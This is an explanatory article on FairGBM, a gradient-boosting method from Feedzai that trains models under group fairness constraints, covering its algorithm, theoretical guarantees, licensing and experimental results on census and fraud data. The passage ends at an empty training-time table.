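# FairGBM: Gradient Boosting Trained under Fairness Constraints

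## What FairGBM is, the problem it addresses and how it was released

FairGBM is a method and software package for training a common kind of prediction model while limiting how much the model's error rates differ between groups of people, such as men and women or older and younger applicants. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software to banks, developed it and published it in 2022 and 2023. Feedzai advertises it by saying that "banks don't have to choose between fair models or models that perform well". Cruz, Belém and colleagues are slightly more cautious in the research paper, *FairGBM*, where they promise "little to no impact on predictive performance" compared with the same kind of model without fairness constraints. They also promise training times about a tenth of those of earlier fairness methods.

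### Boosted trees and their errors

FairGBM trains gradient boosted decision trees (GBDT). A decision tree takes a case through a series of yes-or-no questions (is the applicant's email address less than a month old? is the stated income above some figure?) and ends at a number. One small tree predicts badly, so boosting adds many in sequence, each learning from the errors that the earlier trees combined still make. An applicant's final score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees, which a standard formula turns into a probability. The bank flags everyone whose score is above a threshold it chooses.

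Banks like GBDT models because most of their data is tabular, with one row per customer or transaction and one column per attribute. On such data, these models take little compute to train, handle millions of rows and, when the FairGBM paper came out, gave the best results on many tasks. Feedzai preferred LightGBM, Microsoft's open-source GBDT library, which grows each tree by splitting one leaf at a time instead of a whole level at once. In a trial for a payment processor, Feedzai reports, LightGBM did 12% better than the firm's existing model at detecting fraud in purchases made without a physical card, though this is the vendor's own figure. Pedro Saleiro, one of FairGBM's authors, said in an interview published by Feedzai that losing a few percentage points of accuracy in fraud detection can cost a great deal of money. Firms in this business are therefore unlikely to adopt a fairness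 method that replaces boosted trees with a weaker model, which is why FairGBM is a modified version of LightGBM.

To see what "fair" means here, suppose a bank uses a model to screen online account applications for fraud. A "positive" is an applicant the model flags as a fraudster and the bank turns away. The numbers below are invented.

| | Applicants under 50 | Applicants 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
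| Legitimate applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Legitimate applicants wrongly flagged | 30 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 3% | 8% |
| Fraudsters | 20 | 10 |
| Fraudsters missed | 6 | 3 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives, here the legitimate applicants, that the model wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives, here the fraudsters, that it misses. The true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR, and is 70% for both groups.

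Three fairness criteria are based on these rates. Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same FNR, and this model satisfies it. Predictive equality requires the same FPR, and the model fails because a legitimate older applicant is more than twice as likely to be turned away as a legitimate younger one. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, so the model fails that too. A bank that checked only the overall FPR would miss this disparity, because the model wrongly flags 70 of 1,500 legitimate applicants across both groups, or 4.7%, which is under a ceiling of 5%.

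The right criterion depends on how a positive prediction affects the person who receives it. In fraud screening, being flagged harms the person, so the FPR is the rate to watch. The documentation for Feedzai's *FairGBM* uses the example of a college that admits the candidates a model predicts to be suitable. A qualified candidate should have the same chance of admission regardless of race, so the relevant rate is the FNR, which measures the share of qualified candidates who are rejected. FairGBM can enforce any of the three criteria across two or more groups while also holding the overall FPR or FNR to a target.

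All three criteria compare the model's decisions with the recorded outcomes, which are assumed to be correct. None requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. They compare only groups defined by the sensitive attribute, a characteristic the bank chooses in advance. Feedzai's announcement opens with someone who loses a loan for having the "wrong" zip code. FairGBM would directly even out errors between zip codes only if the bank chose zip code as the sensitive attribute. Otherwise, any help would be a side effect of evening out errors across an attribute that overlaps with zip code, such as race.

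During training, FairGBM pushes the gap between groups in one or two error rates towards a tolerance, which is one percentage point by default. It does this only on the training data, and a model that meets the tolerance can still treat a group badly in ways those error rates don't capture. André Cruz, the paper's first author, therefore overstated what FairGBM does when he said in the company's interview that the model "cannot discriminate based on gender, race, or any other sensitive attribute".

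### Where a fairness method can intervene

Preprocessing changes the data before training. An engineer might alter the labels so that each group has the same share of positives, or alter the features so that they no longer correlate with the sensitive attribute. Any kind of model can then be trained on the altered data, but the training does not ensure that the model is fair.

Postprocessing leaves a trained model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. In the example above, the bank could raise the threshold for older applicants until the model wrongly flags only 15 of the 500 legitimate ones. Both groups then have an FPR of 3%, and predictive equality holds exactly on the data used to set the thresholds. But a higher threshold also lets more fraud through. If the model now misses five of the ten older fraudsters instead of three, the FNR in that group rises to 50%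 and equal opportunity no longer holds.

In-processing methods, such as FairGBM, change the training procedure to make the model itself fairer. Engineers can impose constraints, add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss, or train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output and reward the first when those predictions fail. The hope is that accounting for groups during training will produce a model that is better at telling older customers from older fraudsters, and so lose less performance than moving a decision threshold after training. This is plausible, and theoretical results show that postprocessing can fall well short of the best available model, but experiments are needed to determine how often this matters on real data.

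Group-specific thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. FairGBM needs the sensitive attribute only during training, and the finished model scores applicants without it.

The drawback of in-processing is that each method tends to work with only some kinds of model, and in 2022 there were few good methods for boosted trees. Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library (TFCO) could train models under fairness constraints, but it required models, such as neural networks, whose parameters can be adjusted in small continuous steps. Trees do not meet this requirement because they use hard splits.

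Exponentiated gradient (EG), a method in the open-source fairlearn package, works with GBDT because it treats the model as a black box. It trains a sequence of models on differently weighted copies of the data, then picks one at random for each decision. This multiplies the training time, requires keeping all of the models in memory, and produces only yes-or-no outputs.

EG provides no scores, which is a serious defect for a bank. If one application in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. The bank wants to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly blocking no more than, say, 5% of legitimate customers, and to do that it has to adjust a threshold on the model's scores.

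Catarina Belém, another co-author, said more bluntly in the interview that the existing tools were slow and sometimes buggy, and that they reduced performance so much that companies did not trust them enough to deploy them.

Earlier work had filled part of this gap. In 2019, Vincent Grari and colleagues published a version of gradient tree boosting that used an adversary, a second model trained to predict the sensitive attribute. AdaFair, from the same year, adapted AdaBoost, an older relative of GBDT, but it covered only equalized odds and relied on rules of thumb without theoretical guarantees. The FairGBM paper claimed to supply the first constrained optimization method designed for GBDT, in which the user sets the permitted disparity between groups and training works towards meeting that limit.

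### From Fairband to the ICLR paper

FairGBM was Feedzai's second attempt at the problem. On 17 March 2021 Feedzai (2021) launched Fairband, which searches for better hyperparameters without changing the training algorithm. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the number and size of the trees in a GBDT. The search is worthwhile because two sets of hyperparameters can give models with nearly equal accuracy but quite different fairness.

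*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, calls Fairband a "bandit-based" search, meaning that it gives many candidates a small training budget, drops the weak ones and uses the freed budget to train the rest further. Fairband ranks the candidates by a weighted mix of performance and fairness, and the weights change during the search. The claims in its US patent application, published in Prosecution Insights' *Bandit-Based Techniques for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, include a version that gives fairness more weight after a round in which average fairness fell or average performance rose.

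Feedzai promised that Fairband would raise fairness "by up to 93%, on average", an ambiguous figure because it is described as both a maximum and an average, and that it would do so without additional computation for training. However, Fairband can only choose among the models that ordinary training produces. Feedzai made the same point when it introduced FairGBM, saying that Fairband searches for the fairest model it can find but does not make models fair by design.

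In a later post about an industry award, Feedzai (2025) credited FairGBM with automatically identifying less biased models and thereby "eliminating the need for additional model training costs". That describes Fairband, another Feedzai product. FairGBM changes the training itself, and its training cost needs to be measured.

The public code repository for FairGBM dates from 28 March 2022, according to the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms. The preprint followed on 16 September 2022. Feedzai announced that the algorithm was available in its commercial products and as a public release, and Belém spoke in the interview about seeing the work reach production. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, then accepted the paper as a poster for its 2023 meeting.

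The list of authors varies by source. The ICLR programme lists Cruz, Belém, João Bravo, Saleiro and Pedro Bizarro, who is Feedzai's co-founder and chief science officer. The Python package page for Feedzai's *FairGBM* cites the 2022 preprint with the same five authors. The preprint's current version and the code repository's citation for the ICLR paper add a sixth, Sérgio Jesus. Most likely Jesus joined during revision and the older listings were never updated.

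### Licence and patent

Feedzai called the public version "an open-source release for non-commercial uses", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that prohibit business use. The repository's front page nonetheless displays a badge reading "OSI license", and further down Feedzai asks anyone considering commercial use to write to the company. Ecosyste.ms lists the licence type as "other", the label for terms that do not match a standard licence.

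Saleiro invited universities, research groups and non-profit organisations to try the code and contribute to it, and asked those who wanted to use the algorithm in their own products to get in touch. "Source-available" would be a more accurate description than "open-source", because anyone can inspect the code, but a bank that wants to use it in production has to contact Feedzai first. LightGBM, by contrast, is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially without asking.

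Feedzai's 2025 post also describes FairGBM as "patented", but the records show only an application that seems to match it. Trea's *Pedro Gustavo Santos Rodrigues Bizarro*, a listing of the co-founder's US patents and applications, includes an application called "Constrained optimization for gradient boosting machines", published on 9 March 2023 with Cruz named first. The title and the names fit FairGBM. The listed grants run to April 2025 and do not include it. Feedzai's own list of granted patents as of May 2024, which the company warns may be incomplete, contains nothing resembling FairGBM.

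On these records, FairGBM is patent-pending. A published application gives its owner no patent to enforce until an office grants one. A grant may have come between April and November 2025, or from an office outside the United States. Feedzai was still obtaining patents, and celebrated its hundredth in *The 100-Patent Milestone* (2026).

Such patent applications can stay pending for years. Feedzai filed the one for Fairband in July 2021. According to Prosecution Insights, the US examiner was still rejecting its claims in April 2026, partly on the ground that a person could calculate the averages and weights with pen and paper.

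## How FairGBM trains a model and what theory guarantees

After fitting each tree, FairGBM measures the gap in error rates between groups and uses it to adjust how much each group's mistakes count when fitting the next tree. Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint, set the size of that adjustment. Each multiplier rises as long as the groups' error rates stay too far apart.

### The constrained problem as a game

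Write f for the model, L(f) for its ordinary prediction loss and Rₖ(f) for the error rate of group k, for example its FNR. FairGBM looks for the model with the lowest loss among those in which no group does much better than the worst-off one:

minimize L(f) subject to cₖ(f) ≤ 0 for every group k,

where cₖ(f) = max R(f) − Rₖ(f) − ε

Here max R(f) is the highest error rate of any group and ε is the tolerance. The Lagrangian combines the loss and the constraints into one quantity, with a multiplier λₖ of zero or more on each constraint:

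ℒ(f, λ) = L(f) + Σ λₖ cₖ(f)

Mathematicians treat this as a game between two players, which in FairGBM are two update rules in the training loop. The model player chooses f to minimize ℒ, and the multiplier player chooses the λs to maximize it. If group k breaks its constraint, raising λₖ raises ℒ, and the model player can lower it again only by closing the gap. If the constraint holds with room to spare, the best λₖ is zero, so the constraint no longer affects ℒ. When the loss and constraints are all convex (bowl-shaped), the game has an equilibrium under mild conditions, and the model at that equilibrium solves the original problem.

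### Smooth stand-ins for the error rates

Boosting needs a gradient, which measures how fast the objective changes as each training example's score changes. An error rate has no useful gradient. Suppose the model gives a fraudster a log-odds score of −0.30, which is a 43% probability of fraud and falls below a 50% threshold. Raising the score to −0.29 doesn't change the false negative rate (FNR), because the model still misses the fraudster. The FNR jumps when the score crosses zero and doesn't change otherwise.

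FairGBM therefore replaces each count with a smooth curve, called a proxy. Feedzai uses the two proxies below, where f(x) is the log-odds score and σ is the sigmoid function that converts it to a probability.

| Error | Applies to | Proxy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | actual negatives | log(1 + e^f(x)) | σ(f(x)) |
| False negative | actual positives | log(1 + e^(−f(x))) | σ(f(x)) − 1 |

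A fraudster whom the model badly misses, at log-odds −3, adds 3.05 to the false negative proxy, while one at +3 adds 0.05. Each proxy is the same cross-entropy loss that training already minimizes, restricted to one class. The fairness correction therefore amounts to reweighting the examples every round.

The theory behind this comes from Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), a team mostly at Google. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* used a hinge, a straight line with a kink, as its proxy. Feedzai chose cross-entropy because its slope changes smoothly. Cross-entropy also suits LightGBM better, because LightGBM sets the values in a tree's leaves using the second derivative of the loss, which for a hinge is zero everywhere except at the kink.

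Only the model player needs a gradient with respect to the scores. Updating a multiplier requires only the size of the violation, which can be computed from the real error rates. Cotter and colleagues therefore used the proxies for the model player and the real constraints for the multiplier player, an arrangement they called the proxy-Lagrangian. FairGBM does the same. If both players used proxies, training would even out the groups' average proxy loss, which can differ a good deal from their error rates.

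### One round of training

FairGBM starts from a constant prediction, with every multiplier at zero. Each round of its Algorithm 1 then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the proxy-Lagrangian for each training example at its current score.
2. Measure the groups' real error rates and how far each group breaks its constraint.
3. Fit a small tree to the negative gradients and add it, scaled by a learning rate, to the model.
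4. Add to each multiplier its violation times the multiplier learning rate, and set any multiplier that would fall below zero to zero.

Suppose, ignoring the tolerance, that two groups of 1,000 people have FNRs of 0.30 (A) and 0.20 (B). B's rate is 0.10 below the worst rate, so with a multiplier learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier on B's constraint rises from 0 to 0.01, and A's stays at 0. This round's tree is an ordinary LightGBM tree, because the multipliers were still zero when FairGBM computed the gradients.

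The constraint changes the gradients for the next tree. For an actual positive at log-odds 0, the unconstrained gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, or 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. The minus sign means that raising the score lowers the loss. The constraint adds 0.01 times the slope of A's average proxy loss and subtracts 0.01 times the slope of B's. The main loss is an average over 2,000 people and each proxy loss is an average over 1,000, so on a common scale the adjustment is 2 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.01. The gradient becomes −0.51 for a positive in A and −0.49 for one in B, which is equivalent to weighting positives in A by 1.02 and positives in B by 0.98. Actual negatives keep their usual gradients.

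A tree gives everyone in a leaf the same number. If a leaf holds equal numbers of these A and B positives, −0.51 and −0.49 average to −0.50 and the correction cancels out. So FairGBM can close the gap only where the features put the two groups in different leaves, either because the sensitive attribute is a feature or because other features, such as income or length of employment, correlate with it.

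Part of the correction is giving less weight to B's errors. If B's multiplier reached 0.5 in this example, the weight on B's positives would fall to zero, and above 0.5 training would push their scores down. FairGBM can therefore equalize error rates by making the better-off group worse off, and the constraint does not prevent this.

With the default tolerance of one percentage point, B's multiplier would rise by 0.009 instead of 0.01. The tolerance also limits how fast a multiplier can fall. Even when the groups' rates are identical, the constraint has only 0.01 of slack, so the multiplier falls by at most 0.001 a round. The increase from ten rounds with a ten-point gap would therefore take at least ninety rounds to undo, a long time for a model of 200 trees.

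### Gaps between the proxy and the real constraint

Satisfying FairGBM's proxy constraint does not guarantee that the real fairness constraint is satisfied. Feedzai argues that it does, because each proxy curve lies above the count it replaces. That reasoning works for an upper limit on a single error rate, but a fairness constraint limits the difference between two rates, and the difference between two overestimates can be smaller than the true difference.

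Suppose groups A and B have ten positives each, and the model assigns log-odds of 3 to every positive it classifies correctly. It narrowly misses three in A, at −0.1, and misses two in B by more, at −0.68. The average proxy loss is 0.26 in both groups, so the proxy constraint holds even though the actual false negative rates are 0.30 and 0.20.

The multiplier player is meant to correct this. It uses the real rates, so B's multiplier keeps rising and pushes the model past equal proxy losses. This can fail when the group with the higher proxy loss isn't the one with the higher FNR. If B's two misses were at −3, B's average proxy loss would be 0.65, higher than A's, even though A had the higher FNR. B's multiplier would still rise, but it multiplies the gap between the highest proxy loss and B's own, which would be zero. With A's multiplier also at zero, the next tree would contain no fairness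 correction. The worked round above assumed that A had both the larger proxy loss and the larger FNR.

The printed formulas have some smaller problems:

- **The proxy is too low near the threshold.** At log-odds 0, log(1 + e^f) equals 0.69, but the step it should lie above has a height of 1 there. The curve does not reach 1 until a log-odds of 0.54, or a probability of 63%. The package corrects this with a setting that fixes the proxy's value at zero to 1.
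- **The average is over the wrong people.** The formula averages the proxy over everyone in a group, while an FNR divides by actual positives only. If 20% of A and 10% of B are positive and both have an FNR of 0.30, this way of averaging gives 0.06 and 0.03, a gap that does not exist. The choice also changes the strength of the correction. With ten positives per thousand, dividing by positives would make it a hundred times larger, and the gradients in the worked round would be −1.50 in A and +0.50 in B.
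- **The gradient has an extra factor.** For the worst-off group, the paper multiplies the correction by m − 1, where m is the number of groups. Differentiating the proxy-Lagrangian gives no such factor. With two groups it equals 1 and does no harm, and Feedzai's experiments used two. With five groups, it would make the push on the worst-off group four times too strong.

### What the theorem covers

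Feedzai states that Algorithm 1 converges to an approximately optimal and approximately feasible solution "with known bounds", citing Cotter and colleagues. Their theorem applies to a randomized classifier, which draws one of the models from the training rounds at random for each decision. On average over the draws, this classifier comes close to meeting the real constraints, and its loss is close to that of the best model that meets the proxy constraints. Both guarantees apply to the training data.

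The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each proxy constraint must lie above the real one.
- The model player must have low external regret, meaning that no single fixed model would have done much better over all the rounds.
- The multiplier player must have low *swap* regret, which is stricter. No systematic substitution, such as weighting constraint 2 every time it in fact weighted constraint 1, may have done much better.

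FairGBM fails the first condition, for the reason given above. It also has no mechanism for meeting the third, low swap regret. Cotter and colleagues achieve this by keeping a square matrix of weights and deriving the multipliers from it in each round, whereas FairGBM updates the multipliers with a plain gradient step. FairGBM is therefore close to a simpler procedure that they also tested, for which they write that "we have no theoretical justification". Feedzai calls FairGBM's solution a coarse-correlated equilibrium, but the theorem requires a *semi-coarse* correlated equilibrium, and Cotter and colleagues describe the coarse kind as weaker.

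Cotter and colleagues' guarantee for practical gradient training also requires both the loss and the proxy constraints to be convex. Feedzai argues that boosted trees suit this approach because their loss is convex in the scores, whereas a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. But each of FairGBM's proxy constraints is the difference between two convex curves, which generally isn't convex, and this is why the weight on B's positives can turn negative. The known bounds therefore do not carry over to FairGBM as published.

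This may matter little in practice. Cotter and colleagues compared the swap-regret and plain versions on seven datasets, and the plain one usually had slightly smaller violations and slightly more errors on test data. On one dataset the swap-regret version was considerably better on both measures. They saw no evidence that the extra complexity was worthwhile, but none of their models were boosted trees.

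Boosting has a clear advantage in storing a randomized classifier. TFCO has to keep a copy of the network from each round, and EG has to keep all its models. A boosted model after 50 trees is the first 50 trees of the model after 200, so the final model contains every earlier one. To randomize, a bank would draw a number from 1 to 200 for each applicant and add up the outputs of that many trees, starting with the first.

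Few banks would want to randomize this way, because the same applicant could get different answers on two attempts. Cotter and colleagues also note that randomized models are harder to test and debug, and many of the early models are poor. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2019) proves that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough, where m is the number of constraints. For FairGBM with two groups and both error rates constrained, that would be at most five truncated versions of one model.

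The usual choice is the last iterate, the full model with all its trees, which gives each applicant one fixed score but has no guarantee even when the theorem's conditions hold. Feedzai compared it with the randomized version on census income data and on its own fraud data and found similar results. Cotter and colleagues, however, found that the last iterate was strictly worse than the best one on four of seven datasets, and that the error and the constraint violation kept swinging back and forth during training on data about criminal reoffending. They recommend choosing the best iterate, which requires storing the candidates. Boosted trees need no separate copies, since an earlier iterate is just the full model without its later trees.

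### Setting the operating point

FairGBM measures error rates at one threshold during training, a probability of 0.5 by default. Two groups can have the same false positive rate at 0.5 and quite different rates at 0.3. Feedzai acknowledges that the constraint probably won't hold at other thresholds.

This is a serious limitation for fraud screening. When one application in a hundred is fraudulent, an ordinary model rarely gives anyone a fraud probability above 50%. Both groups then have an FPR near zero, and the model satisfies the constraint without any correction. If the bank later lowers the threshold until it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applicants, the groups' FPRs can differ in a way that training did not correct.

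Feedzai adds a global constraint that the overall FPR be at most 5%. The constraint's multiplier rises while the model wrongly flags more than 5% of legitimate applicants, which pushes their scores down until no more than 5% are above 0.5. Because training adjusts the scores and keeps the threshold at 0.5, FairGBM compares the groups at the threshold the bank will use.

However, a ceiling on FPR can only lower scores. If the model starts with an FPR of 0.1%, the multiplier stays at zero and the ceiling does not change the scores. Reaching an FPR of 5% then requires another way to raise scores, such as LightGBM's option to give the rare positives more weight or a second ceiling on the overall FNR, which the package also supports.

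Because FairGBM trains on a Lagrangian that includes the fairness constraints, its scores no longer approximate true probabilities, according to the paper, although Feedzai's documentation calls them "class probabilities". A score of 0.2 may still help a bank rank applicants, but the bank should not read it as a 20% chance of fraud.

### Settings and stated limits

These are the main settings in Feedzai's package:

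| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `constraint_type` | Error rates to equalize between groups | FPR and FNR |
| `constraint_fpr_tolerance`, `constraint_fnr_tolerance` | Permitted gap between groups | 0.01 each |
| `multiplier_learning_rate` | How fast the multipliers respond | 0.1 |
| `score_threshold` | Threshold for the group error rates | 0.5 |
| `global_constraint_type` | Overall error rate to limit | none |
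| `global_target_fpr`, `global_target_fnr` | Ceiling on that rate | none |
| `global_score_threshold` | Threshold for the overall rate | 0.5 |
| `constraint_stepwise_proxy` | Proxy for the group constraints | cross-entropy |
| `stepwise_proxy_margin` | Value of the proxy at log-odds 0 | 1.0 |

FairGBM's default constraint is equalized odds. The package reads the groups from a single column, so a bank that wants to protect older women has to code each combination of age and sex as its own group. Users also have to choose FairGBM's own loss function, because a standard LightGBM objective trains an ordinary LightGBM model with no fairness constraint.

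The maintainers call FairGBM a research project, warn that its defaults are less robust than LightGBM's, and "earnestly recommend" tuning the multiplier learning rate along with the usual tree settings. This advice makes sense because, with the default settings and a gap of two percentage points, a multiplier grows by only 0.001 a round and reaches 0.2 after 200 trees. A faster rate would close small gaps sooner but could overshoot, because multipliers come down slowly.

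Feedzai lists several limitations in the paper. FairGBM works only with gradient boosting and handles only group metrics, so it cannot enforce individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar predictions. Alexander Vargo and colleagues had already published a boosting method for individual fairness in 2021. Feedzai tested only the cross-entropy proxy and left hinge, sigmoid and squared-loss versions to future work. A sigmoid would be an interesting comparison because it levels off for badly misclassified people, so a few extreme errors could not dominate a group's proxy loss as they do in the example above.

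## The authors' experiments on fairness, performance and speed

Feedzai tested FairGBM on six prediction tasks, five using public US census data and one using its own records of bank account applications to detect fraud. Other researchers can rerun the census tasks. The fraud task, which has very few positives and a limit on false alarms, is closer to the job FairGBM was built for.

### Data and rival methods

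The census tasks come from folktables, a collection that Frances Ding and colleagues published in 2021 as a successor to Adult. Adult is a 1994 census dataset of about 50,000 rows that fairness researchers had used for years. The main task, ACSIncome, has 1.6 million rows from the 2018 American Community Survey. The model uses attributes such as age, education, occupation, race and gender to predict which working adults earn more than $50,000 a year. The other four tasks concern employment, recent house moves, commuting time and public health insurance.

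On the census tasks, the performance measure is accuracy, and the constraint is an equal false negative rate (FNR) for men and women. On ACSIncome, this means the model should misclassify high-earning women as low earners no more often than high-earning men.

The fraud dataset contains more than 500,000 online applications made to a large European consumer bank over eight months, each with 67 features. Many features are aggregates, such as the number of applications in the past hour. Each application was labeled a few months later, when activity on the account had shown whether its owner was a fraudster. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications each month were fraudulent.

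Feedzai trained on the first six months of data, chose models on the seventh and tested them on the eighth, because fraudsters change their tactics and a random split would have made the results look too good. The two groups are applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over. Fraud rates vary clearly with reported age, so Feedzai expected age to be a hard test. Performance is the TPR at an overall FPR of 5%. FairGBM reaches that FPR through its global constraint, while an unconstrained model needs only a different threshold.

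FairGBM had four rivals:

- **LightGBM**, with no fairness constraint.
- **Exponentiated gradient (EG)**, which randomizes among several models.
- **Grid search (GS)**, also from fairlearn, which trains one model for each of several multiplier values and keeps the best.
- **Random-search reweighing (RS)**, a variant of GS that treats the multipliers as one more hyperparameter to draw at random.

EG, GS and RS all trained LightGBM models underneath, so differences in the results come from the fairness method and its tuning.

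### Choosing one model out of 100

Each method could train 100 models. LightGBM, FairGBM and RS trained one model with each of 100 random hyperparameter settings. EG and GS train several models in every run, so Feedzai ran each of them ten times, with ten models per run.

Feedzai then imitated a company with a smaller budget. It drew 20 of the 100 models at random and picked the one with the highest value of

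α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

on the validation data. It repeated this 1,000 times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the winners' scores, for α at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95.

The trade-off weight α sets how much performance counts relative to fairness. At α = 0.75, one point of performance counts as much as three points of fairness, and at α = 0.95 it counts as much as 19. The standard deviations show how much the results vary by chance in the hyperparameter search. They don't include variation from which people ended up in the test data, because all 1,000 repetitions used the same test set.

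The paper reports fairness as a percentage without defining it. The score is most likely the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 100% would mean equal rates. Cruz's later evaluation package, error-parity, scores fairness "as the ratios between group-wise performance metrics", according to its documentation (socialfoundations, *Evaluation and metrics*). That code comes from an older package of Cruz's, according to a comment in socialfoundations' *Source code for error_parity.evaluation*.

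The fraud results also suggest that the fairness score is a ratio. LightGBM scores 36% in one comparison. If the score were 100% minus the gap in percentage points, one group's FPR would have to be at least 64 points above the other's while the overall FPR stayed around 5%. That could happen only if the worse-off group made up less than 8% of legitimate applicants.

When rates are low, even a small difference between groups can produce a low ratio. FPRs of 4.5% and 5.5% differ by one percentage point, FairGBM's default tolerance, but their ratio is only 82%. On the census tasks, the score also depends on whether Feedzai divided FNRs or TPRs. If a model identifies 80% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women, its score is 88% using TPRs and 67% using FNRs. The census scores are therefore more useful for ranking methods than for judging how large a gap remains.

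### Results when fairness carries a quarter of the weight

These are Feedzai's test results at α = 0.75, in percent, with standard deviations:

| Method | ACSIncome fairness | ACSIncome accuracy | Fraud fairness | Fraud TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 81.7 ± 0.1 | 87.5 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 1.6 |
| LightGBM | 74.6 ± 3.6 | 81.1 ± 0.9 | 66.6 ± 14.9 | 61.1 ± 2.9 |
| EG | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 81.6 ± 0.2 | – | – |
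| GS | 65.8 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 98.4 ± 1.7 | 23.7 ± 3.6 |
| RS | 41.5 ± 26.5 | 77.5 ± 3.1 | 84.6 ± 20.9 | 37.4 ± 8.9 |

On ACSIncome, every method except RS came within a percentage point of the others in accuracy, so these methods differed mainly in fairness. FairGBM almost closed the gap between men and women, and it was fairer than every other method at all three values of α (p < 0.01). EG came second. GS was less fair than unconstrained LightGBM, which surprised the authors and led them to suggest that EG, the randomized version, suits this task better.

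The fraud results are more interesting because the methods differ so much. One age group's FPR is about 1.14 times the other's with FairGBM and about 1.5 times with LightGBM. The fairness column means little without the TPR column. GS has the highest fairness score but catches less than a quarter of the fraud. A bank that rejected 5% of applicants at random would also score close to 100% on fairness, and would catch 5% of fraudsters.

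In the fraud test, FairGBM's models varied more than LightGBM's in both fairness and performance. Some extended the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures, but others were poor. This fits the maintainers' advice to tune the settings. A bank that trained a single FairGBM model on the default settings shouldn't expect to match the averages in the table.

Feedzai added the other four census tasks during peer review, and FairGBM's lead is smaller on at least two of them:

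| Method | Commuting time: fairness | Commuting time: accuracy | Public insurance: fairness | Public insurance: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 97.6 ± 2.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 97.9 ± 0.7 | 80.1 ± 0.2 |
| LightGBM | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 66.6 ± 0.2 | 89.4 ± 1.6 | 78.7 ± 0.5 |
| EG | 95.7 ± 3.1 | 66.2 ± 0.8 | 98.9 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 0.2 |
| GS | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 66.6 ± 0.5 | 97.7 ± 0.3 | 80.1 ± 0.2 |

FairGBM is ahead of EG on commuting time, but by less than the spread of EG's results. FairGBM, EG and GS are effectively tied on public insurance. On that task's validation data, FairGBM led EG by 99.5% to 98.6%, but it fell slightly behind on the test data, so a little of its fairness did not carry over to new people.

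The paper states that FairGBM "consistently achieves improved predictive performance for the same value of fairness" compared with other in-processing methods, but the public insurance results don't support "consistently". The results better support the weaker claim in the conclusion, that FairGBM is more consistent across datasets. GS did well on public insurance and badly on ACSIncome, commuting time and fraud, whereas FairGBM was at or near the top on all four.

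### The cost in performance

In the fraud table, LightGBM catches less fraud than FairGBM, 61.1% against 65.9%, even though its training has no fairness constraint to satisfy. This comes from how Feedzai chose the models. Without the constraint, LightGBM's models are fair only through a lucky choice of hyperparameters, and on this dataset the fairer ones tend to catch less fraud. Fairness counts for a quarter of the selection score, so Feedzai passed over LightGBM models that catch more fraud in favor of fairer ones.

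The fraud results at two values of α make this visible:

| Method | TPR at α = 0.75 | Fairness at α = 0.75 | TPR at α = 0.95 | Fairness at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 61.1% | 66.6% | 67.3% | 36.0% |
| FairGBM | 65.9% | 87.5% | 66.6% | 80.2% |

At α = 0.75, the fairer of LightGBM's two average results scores 0.75 × 61.1 + 0.25 × 66.6 = 62.5, and the one with better detection scores 0.75 × 67.3 + 0.25 × 36.0 = 59.5. The rule therefore ranks the fairer result higher, even though its TPR is 6.2 points lower. The comparison at 0.75 is a reasonable way to find which method offers the best compromise, but it doesn't show what a bank would lose by switching from the LightGBM model it would otherwise have deployed.

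The results at α = 0.95 are more useful for answering that, because the rule then picks LightGBM models almost purely for performance. On the fraud data, FairGBM's TPR is 0.7 points lower than LightGBM's, a difference that Feedzai found statistically insignificant, while one age group's FPR falls from about 2.8 times the other's to about 1.25 times. On ACSIncome, LightGBM reaches 82.0% accuracy and FairGBM 81.8%. These small losses are the paper's best evidence for "little to no impact on predictive performance".

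It is safer, though, to say there was little loss of performance than to say there was none. Going by the dataset's size and monthly fraud rates, the test month held roughly 400 to 1,100 frauds, so a loss of 0.7 points means three to eight more missed frauds. A TPR measured on so few cases has a standard error of about 1.4 to 2.3 points, so a real loss of a point or two could easily have gone undetected. Saleiro himself argued that a few points matter a great deal in fraud detection.

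The LightGBM baseline may also have been weak. On public insurance at α = 0.95, LightGBM averaged 79.3% accuracy, while FairGBM had 80.2%, GS 80.1% and EG 80.0%. I would expect the unconstrained model to be at least as accurate as the others, since GS and EG use LightGBM as their base model.

Feedzai's random search may have found poor LightGBM settings, or the selection rule may have passed over better ones, since even α = 0.95 puts some weight on fairness. A LightGBM model with 80.1% accuracy would not have been chosen if its fairness was below about 70%. Choosing LightGBM on performance alone, with α = 1, would have shown which explanation is right. If better-performing LightGBM models existed, fairness on this task requires giving up more performance than the results suggest.

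### Training time

Feedzai measured the total time to train each method's 100 models on a computer with an Intel i7-8650U, a laptop processor, and 32 GB of memory:

| Method | ACSIncome, hours | Relative to LightGBM | Fraud, hours | Relative to LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
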